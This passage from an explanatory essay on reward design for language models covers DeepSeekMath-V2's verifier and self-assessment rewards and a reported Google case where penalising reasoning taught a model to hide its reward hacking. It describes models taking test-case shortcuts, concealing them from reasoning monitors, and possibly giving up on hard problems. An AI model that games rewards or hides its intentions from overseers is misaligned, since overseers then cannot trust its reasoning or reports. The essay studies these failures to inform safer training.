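This formula rewards a correct score even when the criticism behind it is false. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier that misses this error but invents an arithmetic slip elsewhere can also give 0.5 and earn full reward. The same problem occurs in ordinary mathematics training when a model is rewarded for a lucky guess. It matters here because the proof-writing model later uses the verifier's criticisms to revise its work.

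Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's assessments. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating, from 0 to 1. In this formula, the match with the mathematicians' score acts as an outcome reward, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ as a process reward. Because the formula multiplies them, a convincing criticism earns nothing if the score is wrong by a full point.

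With this change, the average quality of the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write assessments that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change would have been better evidence.

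### Rewarding the model for judging its own proof

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They responded by rewarding both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

$$R_Z = \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, also written $s$, and $s'$ is the score that the policy gives its own proof. $R_{\text{meta}}$ now rates the policy's written self-assessment. The table works out the reward for some typical cases, assuming the format is correct:

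| Proof | Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Rating of the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the policy recognises this | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor error, which the policy describes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor error, which the policy denies | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatal error, which the policy describes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, which the policy denies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

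With these weights, the policy can't gain reward by making a proof worse and then describing its faults accurately. Lowering the proof by one level loses 0.38, and a perfect self-assessment earns at most 0.24.

The policy may still have an incentive to give up on hard problems. If it writes no real proof and truthfully scores its work 0, it could earn a reward of 0.24. Suppose it instead makes a serious attempt and always declares the proof correct. If the attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise contains a fatal error, the average reward is $q$. Giving up would then earn more reward on average whenever $q$ is below 0.24. Partial credit for nearly correct proofs weakens this incentive, as does any ability the policy has to find real faults in its failed attempts. Shao and colleagues do not report that the policy learned to give up.

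Without an answer key, outcome, process and consistency rewards are harder to tell apart. $R_Y$ is a single score for the finished proof, like an outcome reward, but it depends on whether the steps are valid, as a process reward does. $1 - |s' - s|$ is closest to a consistency reward, since it measures how well the policy's score for its own proof agrees with the verifier's. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is a process reward for the self-assessment.

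This arrangement avoids two of the failures seen in smaller models. The verifier does not score steps separately, so the policy cannot increase its reward by splitting or merging them. The policy also cannot earn the consistency part of the reward just by repeating the same answer, as it could under majority voting, because its assessment has to match the verifier's.

The graded text also differs from that in most PRM experiments. The policy can reason at length before giving a final response that contains a proof and a self-assessment. The verifier judges this finished proof, which the policy is supposed to write for a reader, rather than every false start. This avoids the trouble PRMs have with models that make mistakes and later correct them.

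### Retraining the verifier

DeepSeek also took on the extra work of retraining a reward model, which it had avoided with R1. It alternated between training the verifier and training the proof writer, and the verifier learned from new proofs that were hard to judge. This gives the proof writer less time to exploit any one weakness in the verifier than it would have with a fixed PRM.

Labelling so many proofs by hand would have been slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

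1. The verifier assesses each proof several times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the program runs several meta-verifications and accepts the fault if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score pass this check, that score becomes the label.
4. If no assessment finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a label of 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

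In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, but give no figure.

The main risk is that the verifier and the proof writer miss the same errors. In each round, the proof writer starts as a copy of the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs. If neither can recognise a certain kind of error, proofs that contain it get a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

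Extra assessments by the verifier help only if each has some chance of finding the error. If each assessment has a 5% chance of detecting a subtle gap, and the assessments are independent, 64 of them all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time.

### How good the proofs were

Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs for three competitions:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
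|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is well above that year's best human score of 90. These grades are the strongest evidence that the model did more than learn to get high scores from its verifier, because people graded the proofs that the verifier had rated highest.

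The results depend on a large search as well as on training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised each of the best 64 proofs once for each of eight assessments, producing 512 new proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. The search stopped early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. A model trained on the proof score alone might also have done well with this much computation. Shao and colleagues did not test this, so the contribution of the self-assessment reward is unknown.

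In other tests, DeepSeek used its own final verifier to grade the proofs, and that verifier might be biased towards the style of the model trained against it. In one test, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. In another, on 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems, repeated revision raised the model's average score.

DeepSeek released the model, so outsiders can have its proofs graded independently. They can less easily check what happened during training, such as how often the verifier gave bad proofs high scores. The competition results do not show how often this happened, because they cover only the best proofs from a long search on 24 problems.

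### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

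The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. To estimate the effect of training on the reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any released model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
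| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably hacking more by the end of the run, though anyone judging by its wording would have concluded that it was hacking much less. If hacks rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in telltale wording, so the model probably also used fewer telltale words about the hacks it still mentioned.

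In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, the frequency of such terms stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since a policy can learn more shortcuts during training just because they earn reward. Earlier laboratory experiments also found that penalising signs of cheating in a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

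### Why wording and validity are different targets

If a policy writes 20 − 12 = 9, it has to correct the subtraction to satisfy an accurate PRM, which also improves the solution. But a policy can avoid a penalty for admitting a shortcut without improving its solution. For example, if it writes, "I will return the expected outputs for these tests," and then writes a program that does so, it can avoid the penalty by deleting that sentence and leaving the program unchanged.

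A larger penalty does not solve this. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, the policy cannot solve the problem honestly, and the penalty $p$ applies only when the reasoning reveals the shortcut:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | $1 - p$ |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 1 |

For any positive $p$, the model earns the most by using the shortcut without mentioning it. Raising $p$ only increases the advantage of leaving it unmentioned. To discourage the shortcut itself, the penalty has to depend on whether the program contains it, regardless of whether the reasoning mentions it.

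DeepSeekMath-V2 creates the opposite incentive by giving its policy up to 0.24 for accurately describing a fatal error in its proof and nothing for denying the error. This works because the verifier can look for the error in the proof whether or not the policy admits it. If the verifier could find only the errors that the policy mentioned, the policy would earn the full reward for a flawed proof by not mentioning any.

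The Berkeley stress test showed that a PRM can also reward wording, so training on its scores can change how the policy describes its reasoning. R1's safety reward could create a similar problem, because a policy might satisfy it by leaving a harmful consideration out of its reasoning while still acting on it.

Models may also become better at this kind of concealment. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, so the same penalty might change the wording less, or more slowly, in another company's model.

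Google's figures come from one small run. To check them, outsiders would need the model's responses and the method Google used to decide which solutions were hacks and which hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning. How Google identified those mentions is especially important. If Google searched for a list of words, a model that replaced "hack" with "workaround" would seem to have stopped mentioning its shortcuts, even though a person reading the reasoning could still see them.
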